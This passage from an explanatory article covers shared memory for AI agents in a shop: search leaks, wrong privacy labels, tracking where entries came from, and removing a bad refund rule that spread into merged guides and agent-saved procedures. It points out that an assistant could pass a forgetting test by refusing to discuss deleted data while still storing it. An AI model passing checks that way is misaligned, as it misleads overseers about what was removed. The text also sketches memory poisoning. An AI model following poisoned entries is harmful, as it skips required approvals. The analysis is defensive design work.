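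MemClaw's search also leaked. In one test, agents searched 164 times for entries they weren't allowed to see and got the entry 72 times, even though they set their own group as a filter each time. In another test, 80 searches from outside the group returned nothing, so the leak rate depends on the setup. A missing check in software is easier to fix than a model's judgement, because a programmer can find the fault and test the repair.

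Storing a user's name with an entry doesn't by itself restrict who can read it, because stored details don't automatically become filters. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a guide from the database company Neo4j, warns about this and also warns against retrieving a short list of results and then filtering it. If the retriever returns five entries and the program removes four that Tom isn't allowed to read, he gets only one, even if the store has lower-ranked entries he could read.

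A database also enforces labels that are wrong. In *AIM*, the index enforces access, but an automatic classifier determines what is private. If the classifier labelled Ines's appointment as shared, every colleague's assistant could retrieve it. Permissions also can't determine which information is appropriate for a task, since Ines's manager may know why she is away but shouldn't put the reason on the staff rota. The database should therefore limit what the model can read, and the model should select what is appropriate only from that.

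Gupta and colleagues tried adding a separate check on what the model passes on. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, the better of two checks cut inappropriate details from 25% to 6%, but it also cut the share of necessary facts that got through from 97% to 78%.

Operators can also limit what they store. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes shared workspaces that keep settings, code and finished work but not conversations. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data without changing the original.

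### Why deleting one entry isn't enough

Suppose a manager discovers Karel's rule three weeks after he added it. By then, other entries depend on it:

- The store has merged his rule with advice from Ines about receipts and from Rui about card payments, and now has one refund guide.
- Tom's agent has read the guide and saved a procedure for returned coffee machines, which has no step for a manager's approval.
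- Another employee's agent has copied the procedure into her personal collection.

Deleting Karel's entry changes none of these. Searching for "2,000 euros" might find the guide, but it would miss the procedure, which mentions no limit. If the system dropped Karel's name when it merged the entries, nobody can tell which part of the guide came from him.

The forgetting questions in *GATEMEM* test only whether the assistant reveals or confirms deleted information. *GATEMEM* doesn't claim that the text has been removed from databases, search indexes or summaries. An assistant could pass by refusing to discuss Ines's appointment while the store still contained it. Refusing to quote Karel's rule also wouldn't help if the assistant still followed the coffee machine procedure.

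Users can't rely on adding a correction instead of removing an entry, because the system may reject the correction. MemClaw compares each new entry with existing ones and rejects near-duplicates before it looks for contradictions. Refund limits of 200 and 2,000 euros differ by a single digit, so it could reject a correction from one to the other as a duplicate. In a test with 400 entries, it rejected 206, although many of these were exact copies that the test program had generated. In all 90 cases where it accepted two contradictory entries, it marked the older one as outdated.

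### What a removal needs from the record

For the shop to find everything that depends on Karel's rule, the provenance of each entry has to include:

- a permanent identifier for the entry and for each version of it
- the contributor, the time and the original message or document
- the identifiers of all the entries that the model received when it wrote this one
- what the model or program did with them, such as copying, merging or summarising
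- the places that received a copy, including personal collections and search indexes
- the answers and actions in which an agent used the entry

The system can then follow the links forward from Karel's rule to the guide, the procedure and the personal copy. It should hide all of them at once, since hiding is quick and reversible. It can rebuild the guide from Ines's and Rui's advice only if it kept their original entries after the merge. Someone then has to check the procedure, because removing a bad premise doesn't restore the missing step. The record of answers and actions shows which refunds a manager should review.

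Margalit and colleagues tested whether MemClaw, a live service, could preserve such links. They created 50 chains of four entries, with each entry naming the one before it, and MemClaw reconstructed every chain with the correct authors. Their test program supplied the links, so the result shows that the service keeps the links it receives. In everyday use, the software around the model would have to add them, because a model may not report everything it has read.

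A complete record can also link too many entries to a contribution. If an agent receives five entries before writing a new one, the record links the new entry to all five, even if the agent used only one. If 5% of the store is already linked to Karel's rule and the five entries are chosen at random, the new entry has a 23% chance of being linked to his rule too. Once 20% is linked, the chance is 67%. Real retrieval isn't random, so most of the links would stay among entries about refunds, but the shop still shouldn't delete every linked entry. It could regenerate each one without Karel's rule and keep those that come out the same.

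### Rolling back the whole store

Without these links, the shop could restore a backup of the store from the day before Karel added his rule. This would remove the rule, the guide and the procedure even if nobody knew how they were related. But if staff add 20 entries a day, the store will have gained 420 in three weeks, and restoring the backup would also discard the other 417. The copy in the other employee's personal collection would survive unless the shop restored that collection too.

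The shop could save the newer entries first and add the good ones back afterwards. To do that safely, it would have to know which entries an agent wrote after reading Karel's rule, and it doesn't. Rollback makes more sense when an attacker has added thousands of entries in an hour, since the store will have gained few good ones in that time.

Restoring an old copy also reverses legitimate deletions. If Ines had the note about her hospital appointment removed last week, it would reappear. The shop would need to keep a separate list of deleted entries' identifiers, without their text, and delete those entries again before anyone's assistant searched the restored store. It would also have to apply current permissions to the old entries, or Tom would regain access to the supplier contracts he could read in March.
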